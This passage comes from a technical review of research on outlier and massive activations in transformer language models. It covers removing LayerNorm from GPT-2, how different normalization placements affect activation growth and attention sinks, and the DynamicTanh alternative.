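The table supports a broad link between kurtosis and damage from rounding, but not a precise one. Raising ε lowered the pre-norm model's kurtosis and more than tripled its 8-bit perplexity. A pre-norm model that the team trained with gated attention had a higher kurtosis than the default pre-norm model (28.8 versus 25.6) but a much lower 8-bit perplexity (17.04 versus 63.4).

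SOAP does not always make a model easier to quantize. In 4-bit tests by Vlassis and colleagues, among models with 125 million parameters and equal loss, SOAP had an average accuracy of 46.4%, against 45.2% for AdamW. At 760 million parameters, SOAP had 46.2% and AdamW 59.2%.

He et al. tested SOAP only on small models and left larger ones to future work. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has since applied SOAP to a model with 30 billion parameters, where it reached a slightly lower training loss than Muon.

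### Reconciling the results with the 2023 study

The conclusion of He and colleagues seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues, who had confidently ruled out LayerNorm as the source of the alignment between outliers and coordinate axes. But the single-gain model that Elhage and colleagues trained removed only the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes. It kept the division by the vector's size, as did He and colleagues' run without any gain, so neither experiment shows what happens without that division.

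The division treats all directions alike, so it cannot determine which coordinate becomes large, but it can still help a large value grow. Once an entry dominates, the division keeps its further growth from affecting later blocks and shrinks its gradient. Adam's per-weight steps offset the smaller gradient. On this account, normalization allows large values to keep growing, while Adam drives the growth and sets its direction. This would explain why changing either one helps, although no run in the study tests the mechanism.

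Experiments outside language modelling only partly match the language-model results. He and colleagues trained a simple six-layer, attention-free network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Adam produced higher kurtosis than SGD both with and without normalization layers, and normalization raised kurtosis under both optimizers. The highest values were only around 40.

They also trained an image transformer with pre-norm and AdamW, which together produce extreme outliers in text models. Its kurtosis, averaged over layers, peaked at about 20 and then fell sharply, ending below that of the OP version. Pre-norm and a diagonal optimizer therefore don't guarantee extreme outliers, and something about training on text must also contribute.

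## 2024 to 2025: LayerNorm is removed from trained GPT-2 models

He and colleagues trained their Outlier Protected models without normalization on the residual stream from the first step. Researchers can also take a trained model, replace its normalization layers with fixed linear maps, and train it a little longer so that it adapts. Training from scratch shows which extreme values form without the layers. Removing the layers after training can show whether the finished model still depends on normalization and whether it can also lose its extreme values, but it cannot show what caused those values, because the weights already produce them.

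Researchers removed LayerNorm to make models easier to interpret. A normalization layer makes the effect of each component depend on the size of the whole residual stream, which makes it harder to trace a prediction back to individual parts of the model. Before this work, the only available language models without normalization were tiny. One was *TinyModel*, a four-layer model with 44 million parameters that Noa Nabeshima trained on simple children's stories. Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, including Heimersheim, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

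### Replacing the standard deviation with a constant

The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation σ. Both papers replace σ, which LayerNorm computes anew for every token, with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+b_i$$

This works well for most tokens because their standard deviations are similar, but the first token's is much larger. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, which has a width of 1,024, the first token's vector has a length of about 3,600, compared with about 400 for other tokens. Ignoring the mean, the standard deviation is the length divided by √1024, or 32, so it is about 112 for the first token and 12.5 for the others. The average over a passage of 1,024 tokens is 12.6. Dividing by 12.6 gives ordinary tokens almost the same vectors as LayerNorm did, but the first token's vector reaches the next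 block with a length of 286 instead of 32.

The √*d* limit on normalized entries also disappears, so a spike reaches the next block in proportion to its full size.

### The procedure on GPT-2 Small

When Heimersheim froze every layer at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 for the unmodified model. Freezing the layers one by one worked because the model could recover from each change with further training on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training text.

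The first position needed a constant of its own. Heimersheim ran 16 passages through the model and computed one average from the first tokens and another from the rest. End-of-text markers, which also have long vectors, used the first-token constant in the layers that feed the values. The normalization layer before each attention block had two separate conversions, one for the input to the queries and keys and one for the input to the values. The best run followed this schedule, with about 490,000 tokens per step:

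| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | none, all LayerNorm layers active |
| 200 to 420 | inputs to the feed-forward blocks, one layer every 20 steps |
| 440 to 660 | inputs to the queries and keys, one layer every 20 steps |
| 680 to 1,010 | inputs to the values, one layer every 30 steps |
| 1,040 | final LayerNorm |
| 1,060 | end-of-text markers switch to the ordinary constant |
| 1,160 | first position switches to the ordinary constant |

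The loss jumped after a conversion, in some cases to about 20, and then came back down. In a run that converted many layers at the same step, the held-out loss never fell below 3.1.

The inputs to the values were the most sensitive. A likely reason is that many heads place most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is small, so they add little to the residual stream. If the first token's input becomes nine times too long, its value vector grows too, and all these heads add more to the stream at every position. An error in the queries or keys does less direct damage, since softmax still produces weights that add up to one.

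Heimersheim compared the converted models with controls that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. HellaSwag, which Owen and colleagues also used, tests everyday reasoning. The Pile is a broader collection of text.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Control, 1,000 steps | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.8% |
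| Without LayerNorm, 1,000 steps | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.5% |
| Control, 1,200 steps, falling learning rate | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| Without LayerNorm, 1,200 steps, falling learning rate | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

The converted models beat the original on OpenWebText only because they had trained on it. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raised loss there by 0.025 to 0.034, which makes perplexity about 3% higher. The HellaSwag scores are not very informative, since guessing among four answers already gives 25%. On The Pile, the best run's loss was 0.05 higher, and Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise loss by about as much. This increase is noticeable but far smaller than one would expect from removing something the model relies on for its predictions.

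### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni's team found that the original code had not correctly applied the special constant for the first position. After the fix, the conversions went more smoothly, but switching the first position to the ordinary constant at the end almost always ruined the model.

The published method instead uses a single constant for all positions and trains the model to give every token a similar standard deviation. It does this with an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty added to the prediction loss:

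$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{all tokens}}\,(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token *t* just before the final normalization layer. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty applies to every token, so it pushes the first token's standard deviation towards that of the others. An earlier version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

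Baroni and colleagues also kept updating each layer's average until they froze it, because the averages drift during fine-tuning. They made 37 conversions in GPT-2 Small, spaced two or three steps apart, and 145 in GPT-2 XL, spaced four to six steps apart. GPT-2 XL needed about 410 million tokens of text, only 2.6 times as much as GPT-2 Small, although it has about 12 times as many parameters.

| Model | Layers | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, no LayerNorm |
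|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises GPT-2 XL's loss on OpenWebText by about 0.03, and the increase does not grow with model size. The gap to the control stayed about constant with longer fine-tuning, so normalization seems to give these models a small lasting benefit.

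Before the filtering used in the last two columns, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, compared with 2.47 for the control. Its median loss was normal, and three of about 10,000 passages caused the high average. These passages contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that are missing from the fine-tuning text. After such a character, the loss on single tokens reached 5 million.

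A loss that large requires enormous logits. When the model is confidently wrong, the loss is roughly the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the correct token:

$$\ell=\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y\;\approx\;\max_j z_j-z_y$$

So the gap must have been about 5 million. An intact GPT-2 XL cannot produce such a gap, because the final LayerNorm limits every vector's length to √1600, or 40, before applying the gain and bias. Normalization may therefore do little on familiar text but still prevent extremely large outputs on unfamiliar text. The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can reach comparable performance without it.

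### The first token becomes ordinary

In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and Baroni's team attributes the jump to attention. In the model without LayerNorm, the length stays between 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to the lengths of other tokens' vectors.

Any spike in the thousands must therefore be gone. A smaller spike of a few hundred could remain, though, and vector lengths can't be used to tell whether ordinary tokens still have outlier dimensions, because their vectors were never unusually long.

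The auxiliary loss directly penalizes a long first-token vector, but the vector also shrank in runs without that loss, probably because of the constant divisor. Under LayerNorm, a long vector doesn't disrupt later blocks, because each block's normalization layer divides the length out. With a constant divisor, the extra length reaches every block, and fine-tuning can lower the loss by shrinking it. This fits the idea that normalization allows extreme values to persist, but it doesn't show how the long first-token vector arose during GPT-2's original training, which used LayerNorm throughout.

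Attention sinks mostly survived the removal of LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues used Gu and colleagues' cutoff, counting a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of the attention. The share of such heads fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, while the first token's peak length fell by a factor of seven or more. GPT-2 can therefore keep most of its sinks without the long vector, much as Park's model had sinks without outliers. But these heads learned their sinks while the long vector was present, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sinks would have formed without it.

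GPT-2 was also an easy test case. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing its massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1%, while the same operation destroyed the performance of Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Massive activations should be easier to remove from a model that hardly depends on them.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Removing LayerNorm made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

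Part of the reason lies in a few neurons in the last feed-forward block, which *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes as working through the final normalization layer. Such a neuron adds a long vector *v* to the stream in a direction that the output matrix *W* almost ignores, so $Wv\approx 0$. If *v* is at right angles to the stream vector *x* and the final layer is an RMSNorm without a gain, the logits become

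$$\sqrt d\,\frac{W(x+v)}{\lVert x+v\rVert}\approx\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt d\,\frac{Wx}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same but the probabilities move closer together. For example, if there are only two tokens, with logits 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98.2%. If *v* is as long as *x*, the factor is about 0.71 and that probability drops to 94.4%. If a constant replaces the standard deviation, the logits are proportional to $W(x+v)\approx Wx$, so the neuron has almost no effect.

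Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons in that model still had the same large weights, pointing in the same kind of direction, but they could no longer act through LayerNorm's division because it had been removed.

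These neurons do not fully explain the increase in loss after LayerNorm is removed. When the team disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy dropped to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a loss gap of about 0.06 remained between the two models. The overconfidence largely disappears in GPT-2 XL, the largest model. Without LayerNorm, its entropy was 2.38, between the original's 2.40 and the control's 2.36, and its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

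### Direct logit attribution and attribution patching

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, adds to the logits directly, leaving aside its influence on later blocks. The standard method multiplies the component's output *c* by the output matrix and divides by the scale σ that the final LayerNorm computed for the full stream *r*. The true direct effect is the change in the logits when *c* is missing, and without *c* the scale would be different too. Leaving out the mean, gain and bias, the two quantities are

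$$\mathrm{DLA}=\frac{Wc}{\sigma(r)},\qquad \mathrm{Direct\ effect}=\frac{Wr}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{W(r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

and they differ by

$$\mathrm{Direct\ effect}-\mathrm{DLA}=W(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)$$

The error is large when the rest of the residual stream is large, even if the scale barely changes. If the other components together give a token a logit of 15, and leaving out one head lowers the scale by 1%, the estimate is off by 0.15, which can be about as large as the head's whole contribution.

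For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found an average error of 49% of the average direct effect. The error was 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The 0% follows from the last formula, because a constant scale makes the bracket vanish. The experiment's new finding is the 49% error, which shows how inaccurate a common method can be in an ordinary model. The logit lens passes through the same final normalization layer.

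Attribution patching is a shortcut for a slower method, activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt that leads it to a wrong answer, swaps in one activation *a′* from a prompt that leads to the right one, and measures the change in the output *f*. This takes a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from the gradient:

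$$f(a')-f(a)\approx\nabla f(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

LayerNorm was a leading suspected cause of the errors in this estimate. Lengthening a vector does not change its normalized version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. The estimate therefore misses the effect of any large change along that direction, such as one that reverses the vector.

Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimate more accurate. Baroni and colleagues compared both methods on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The improvement averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so it was indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that the error comes from the model's other nonlinear parts, including softmax and the feed-forward blocks. They tested only one task, but they swapped activations in the residual stream just before each layer,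 where the estimate is known to be especially poor in models with LayerNorm.

### RMSNorm models and the final layer

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, extended the idea to RMSNorm and to training from scratch. Their layer blends normalization with a fixed scaling:

$$\tau\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,g_i+(1-\tau)\,c\,x_i\,\tilde g_i$$

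The gate τ stays at 1 for the first 5% of training, then falls smoothly to 0 in all chosen layers at the same time. The constant *c* comes from averages the layer collects during the first phase.

In models with 1 to 30 million parameters trained on children's stories, removing all but the final normalization layer raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing that one as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. These models still had full normalization early in training, so the results do not isolate its effect on how extreme values begin.

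The final layer proved harder to remove for a reason that has nothing to do with outliers. If the correct token already has the highest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number *s* above 1 always lowers the loss, since every exponent below is negative:

$$\ell=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,s(z_j-z_y)}\Big)$$

A model with a final normalization layer cannot lower its loss just by lengthening the residual stream. Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly when they trained without this layer. A penalty that holds the stream's length near a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

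The same method worked on GPT-2, where it lowered the gate for all layers at once. Heimersheim's attempt to freeze every layer together therefore probably failed because the change was abrupt, not because it was simultaneous. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 XL reached a loss of 2.514 with only the final LayerNorm and 2.531 with no LayerNorm, both slightly worse than the 2.505 that Baroni's team achieved. On the unfiltered Pile, the losses were 2.53 and 2.65 instead of 130. The runaway logits therefore came from one particular conversion, and even a model with no normalization can avoid them on that text.

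Nobody in this line of work has converted a model larger than GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues said at the 2026 conference that whether the method generalizes to other models is an open question, and Kanavalau and colleagues did not test models with the large outliers of modern language models. Those models would be much harder to convert. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry in a token's vector is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. If the ordinary entries are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 19. A constant chosen for ordinary tokens would then leave the first token's input more than 100 times too long, compared with nine times in GPT-2 Medium.

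## 2025 and 2026: where the normalization layer sits and how massive activations form

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 shortened the first token's vector, but the model was already trained, so the experiment cannot show how that vector became so long. Two groups have since trained models from scratch with the normalization layers in different places. One group also traced massive activations through released models, from the block that writes them to the block that cancels them.

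### Activation growth under three placements

Kim and colleagues trained post-norm, pre-norm and sandwich-norm models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens and repeated every run with five random seeds. They then measured the size and variance of the residual stream at each layer on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

With post-norm, both stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. With pre-norm, the variance grew about linearly with depth at initialization, but exponentially after 6.3 billion tokens of training. A pre-norm block always receives an input of about the same size, so this growth means the deeper blocks had learned to produce larger outputs. With sandwich norm, the residual stream grew much more slowly.

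The slower growth follows from the normalization of each block's output. If every output has variance β₀ and is unrelated to the stream, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{i+1})\approx \mathrm{Var}(x_i)+\beta_0$$

The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 48 blocks. With β₀ = 1 and a starting variance of 1, the final variance is 49, so a typical entry has size 7. If all blocks instead added updates in the same direction, a typical entry could reach 49.

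Variance is a poor guide to massive activations because a few entries can dominate it. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, the four massive activations raise the variance from roughly 0.09 to 250. The variance growth Kim's team measured under pre-norm could therefore come from a few huge values, a general increase, or both.

| Parameters | Post-norm loss | Pre-norm loss | Sandwich-norm loss | Pre-norm runs that diverged |
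|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 2 of 5 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3 of 5 |

One post-norm run diverged, but none of the sandwich-norm runs did. Even at their best learning rates, the post-norm models had a loss of 7.46, which is a perplexity of about 1,700, compared with 31 for pre-norm. Their steady activations may therefore partly reflect how little they had learned.

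To explain the failed pre-norm runs, Kim and colleagues compared gradients in the last feed-forward block. Let *h* be the block's hidden layer, $a=hW$ its output (leaving out the bias), $\hat p$ the predicted probabilities and *y* the correct answer. For pre-norm and sandwich norm respectively,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}=h_i(\hat p_j-y_j),\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\le\frac{4\gamma\sqrt d\,\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

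where γ is the gain. Under pre-norm, a tenfold increase in *h* makes the gradient ten times larger if the prediction error stays the same. Under sandwich norm, *a* grows along with *h*, so the limit does not move. The derivation feeds the stream directly into softmax and leaves out the final normalization layer of real pre-norm models, so it describes a tendency and not the exact gradient.

Unlike the pre-norm models, the sandwich-norm models also normalized the token embeddings. In a separate comparison without embedding normalization and with all output gains fixed at 1, sandwich norm still had a lower loss and fewer gradient spikes than pre-norm, so at least part of its benefit comes from normalizing the blocks' outputs. The OLMo 2 design, which normalizes outputs and adds QK-norm, performed almost as well.

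### One block writes the spike and another cancels it

Shangwen Sun and colleagues recorded which blocks produced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
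| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In each of these models, one or two early feed-forward blocks write the spike. The middle blocks contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected coordinates, so the residual sum carries the spike forward almost unchanged. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Attention blocks can also cancel the spike, and in Qwen3-14B only an attention block does.

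Without the cancellation, the spike would reach the final normalization layer, and the output matrix would receive almost the same vector for every token with a spike. The model could then hardly predict different continuations for those tokens.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Most recent models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of its input:

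$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU hardly changes large positive inputs. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97. In the LLaMA2-7B blocks that write and cancel the spike, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU left the gate vector's direction and length nearly unchanged for tokens with a spike, so SiLU(*z*) can be replaced by *z* for those tokens.

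Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the *i*-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and let $D_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects hidden unit *i* to coordinate *k*. The output in coordinate *k* is then a quadratic form:

$$F(h)_k\approx\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)=h^{\top}U_kh,\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_iu_i^{\top}$$

Since $h^{\top}U_kh$ equals $h^{\top}U_k^{\top}h$, the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$ gives the same result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so

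$$h^{\top}S_kh=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot h)^2$$

In the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, and only its direction *s* matters. RMSNorm gives *h* a length of √*d* once its gain is merged into the next weight matrix. If θ is the angle between *h* and *s*, then $s\cdot h=\sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

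The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square and understates how selective the block is. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/*d*, so an ordinary token receives about λ. At a width of 4,096, a token with cos θ = 0.9 receives 0.81 × 4,096 × λ, or about 3,300λ, while the printed version would give only about 58λ. With the correct formula, an eigenvalue of 0.79 would give that token LLaMA2-7B's value of 2,622.

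The block does this through certain hidden units whose gate and up rows are nearly parallel and whose entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ are unusually large for the affected coordinates. Each of these units roughly squares the input's component along one direction and writes the result to a few coordinates. These coordinates share nearly the same direction *s*, so they spike together, and the ratio between their values is the ratio of their eigenvalues for any token.

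The LLaMA2-7B values that Mingjie Sun's team published in 2024 fit this account. They lie in two coordinates at two tokens. If one token has the values 2,622 and 1,547 and the other has 802 and 477, the ratio between the two coordinates is 1.69 at the first token and 1.68 at the second.

This mechanism does not explain why the values line up with coordinate axes, since it would work equally well after a rotation. The experiments with optimizers and gains address that question.

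### How the first token reaches that direction

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it a weight of exactly one. For this token, the whole attention block reduces to one fixed linear map of the normalized input:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(h)=\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O^{\top}W_V^{\top}\Big)h$$

At later positions, the output also depends on the other tokens, so training can shape this map to turn first tokens towards *s* without turning later tokens the same way.

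Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested how general first-position spikes are by placing every token in each model's vocabulary at the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced a spike there, and the share was at least 98% in all seven models. The same tokens rarely produced spikes at later positions.

A linear map alone can't turn every vector towards *s*, because it sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs. The token embeddings must also share a component that the map amplifies. The exceptions in the vocabulary test support this. They were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values, so training had probably not given them the shared component.

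Periods and line breaks reach the same direction because the early attention blocks process them much like a first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains in these blocks, so their vectors are longer than those of other tokens after normalization. In several heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, which makes their attention output close to that of a first token.

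### From different tokens to one constant vector

RMSNorm then removes nearly everything that distinguishes the tokens with spikes. With the LLaMA2-7B values paired as before, and without the gain, the two tokens look like this:

| Token | Two largest values before RMSNorm | The same values after RMSNorm | A typical other value, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.2 and 0.004 |
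| Period | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.2 and 0.014 |

One spike is more than three times as large as the other, but the next block receives almost the same vector for both tokens. Because only two entries of that vector matter, the key a head computes is essentially a fixed combination of two rows of its key matrix. This is why Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the massive activations implicit parameters.

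A head becomes a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. The team illustrates this with t-SNE plots, which project high-dimensional points into two dimensions. Because t-SNE does not preserve distances, the plots are weaker evidence than the near-identical vectors.

### The same steps in Qwen3-4B

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalization layer before the feed-forward block outputs a much longer vector for the first token than for the rest, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it sharply.

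RMSNorm can produce outputs of different lengths only through its gains. If *g* is the vector of gains, the output has length

$$\sqrt d\,\frac{\lVert g\odot x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

which is largest when *x* has most of its size in coordinates with large gains. Shi's team measured the share of each token's squared output that lay in those coordinates, and in layer 7 it was much higher for the first token than for the others.

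They also removed each part of layer 7 in turn. Without the normalization layer, the massive activation was smaller but persisted. Without the feed-forward block, a large first-token value still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The feed-forward block therefore matters more. But the second result also shows that other layers contribute, despite the single layer in the paper's title. Both tests alter a trained model, so they cannot show what caused the activations during training.

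The two 2026 studies are compatible, because the gains can be merged into the weights that follow them and are therefore part of the quadratic form above. The studies also mostly agree on location. Shi and colleagues place the start of massive activations in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, which contains block 14, and in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, which contains block 8, the first of the two blocks in the table. But He and colleagues found their strongest outliers in a model without gains, so gains can assist the process but aren't necessary for it.

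Shi's team also proposes WeMask, which, before attention, zeroes the first token's coordinates with the largest gains. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, and zeroing 70% still gave 64.6. By contrast, zeroing the coordinates with the largest activations lowered accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The massive activations therefore probably lie among the coordinates with small gains, and WeMask leaves them largely in place.

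The paper attributes attention sinks to the massive activation that emerges in layer 7. Its attention maps complicate this explanation because they show a sink already present in layer 7, where the attention block runs before the feed-forward block. Training runs that suppress massive activations test the claim more directly.

### Changing the normalization in a 7-billion-parameter model

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, changing one part of the setup at a time. They computed the sink ratio with Gu's cutoff of 30% on 64-token passages, but counted a sink on any token in the first half of the passage.

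| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest activation without removing the sinks or raising perplexity. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn sinks without massive activations. Park's Muon-trained model and the converted GPT-2 models had suggested the same thing, but Park had also changed the optimizer, and the GPT-2 models had learned their sinks while they still had LayerNorm.

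Sandwich norm makes a sudden spike difficult. With a gain of 1, each block can add at most 64 to a coordinate at this width, so a value of 520 takes at least nine blocks adding to it with the same sign. The pre-norm value of 3,818 would take at least 60 of the model's 64 blocks. Learned gains can raise this limit, which may be how Gemma 2, another sandwich-norm model, reaches large values.

The row with QK-norm needs a closer look. In this model, QK-norm replaces the normalization of the block's input, so the design is the output-only norm of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and not a true sandwich. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the drop from 520 to 92 as confirmation that models generate spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. But multiplying by a matrix and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing first:

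$$\mathrm{Norm}(W_Kx)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big)$$

A spike would therefore still produce a constant key in this model. But the values and the feed-forward blocks now receive the residual stream at its full size, so a spike of several thousand would disrupt them. That disruption is a more likely reason for the small activations, and it fits He's finding that kurtosis was lowest without normalization on those inputs.

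The paper reports one result per setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars, so perplexity differences of 0.1 to 0.3 may be noise. It states a budget of 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings of 5,000 steps at 2 million tokens per step give only 10 billion. The table also omits the median activation. Output normalization tends to enlarge the ordinary values in the residual stream, so the fall in the maximum does not show how far the max-to-median ratio fell.

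There is no run with original post-norm either. Kim's post-norm models had learned too little to fill that gap, and Gu's comparison used a model with only 60 million parameters. It remains unknown how large the most extreme values become in a well-trained post-norm model with billions of parameters.

### How DynamicTanh works

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced DynamicTanh as a replacement for normalization layers. It processes each number separately:

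$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

The learned number α is shared by all coordinates and tokens in a layer, while γ and β have one value per coordinate. The idea came from plots of LayerNorm's output against its input in trained image and speech models. For any one token, the output is a straight-line function of the input, with a slope that depends on the token's standard deviation. Plotted together, the lines for many tokens formed an S-shaped curve like tanh, with about 99% of the points in its nearly straight middle part.

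RMSNorm has a similar shape when only one coordinate changes. Without a gain,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+C_i}},\qquad C_i=\sum_{j\ne i}x_j^2$$

If $C_i$ stays fixed, the output rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at $\pm\sqrt{d}$. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DynamicTanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates in a related way. It also derives another function that treats outliers more like normalization does.

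In RMSNorm, a spike in one coordinate increases $C_i$ for all the others and shrinks them. A function of a single coordinate, such as DynamicTanh, cannot reproduce this effect. For the vector with one entry of 3,000 and 767 entries of 1, RMSNorm outputs 27.7 for the large entry and 0.009 for each of the others. With α = 0.2 and before γ and β, DynamicTanh outputs 1 and 0.197. The large entry is then only about five times the others, and the token keeps its other information. A spike in the stream therefore cannot turn different tokens into one constant vector.

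Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, and DynamicTanh came within 0.01 of RMSNorm's loss at every size. They first had to tune the starting value of α, which needed to be smaller for wider models and larger in attention blocks than elsewhere. Their image models failed to train when they kept α but removed the tanh squashing.

The low maximum activation in the 7-billion-parameter DynamicTanh model agrees with Owen's result at one billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's sink ratio of 61% was the highest in the normalization comparison, and the first token still served as the sink. Something other than a massive activation must therefore make the first token's key recognizable, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues do not identify it.

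### Replacing the feed-forward block and resizing the heads

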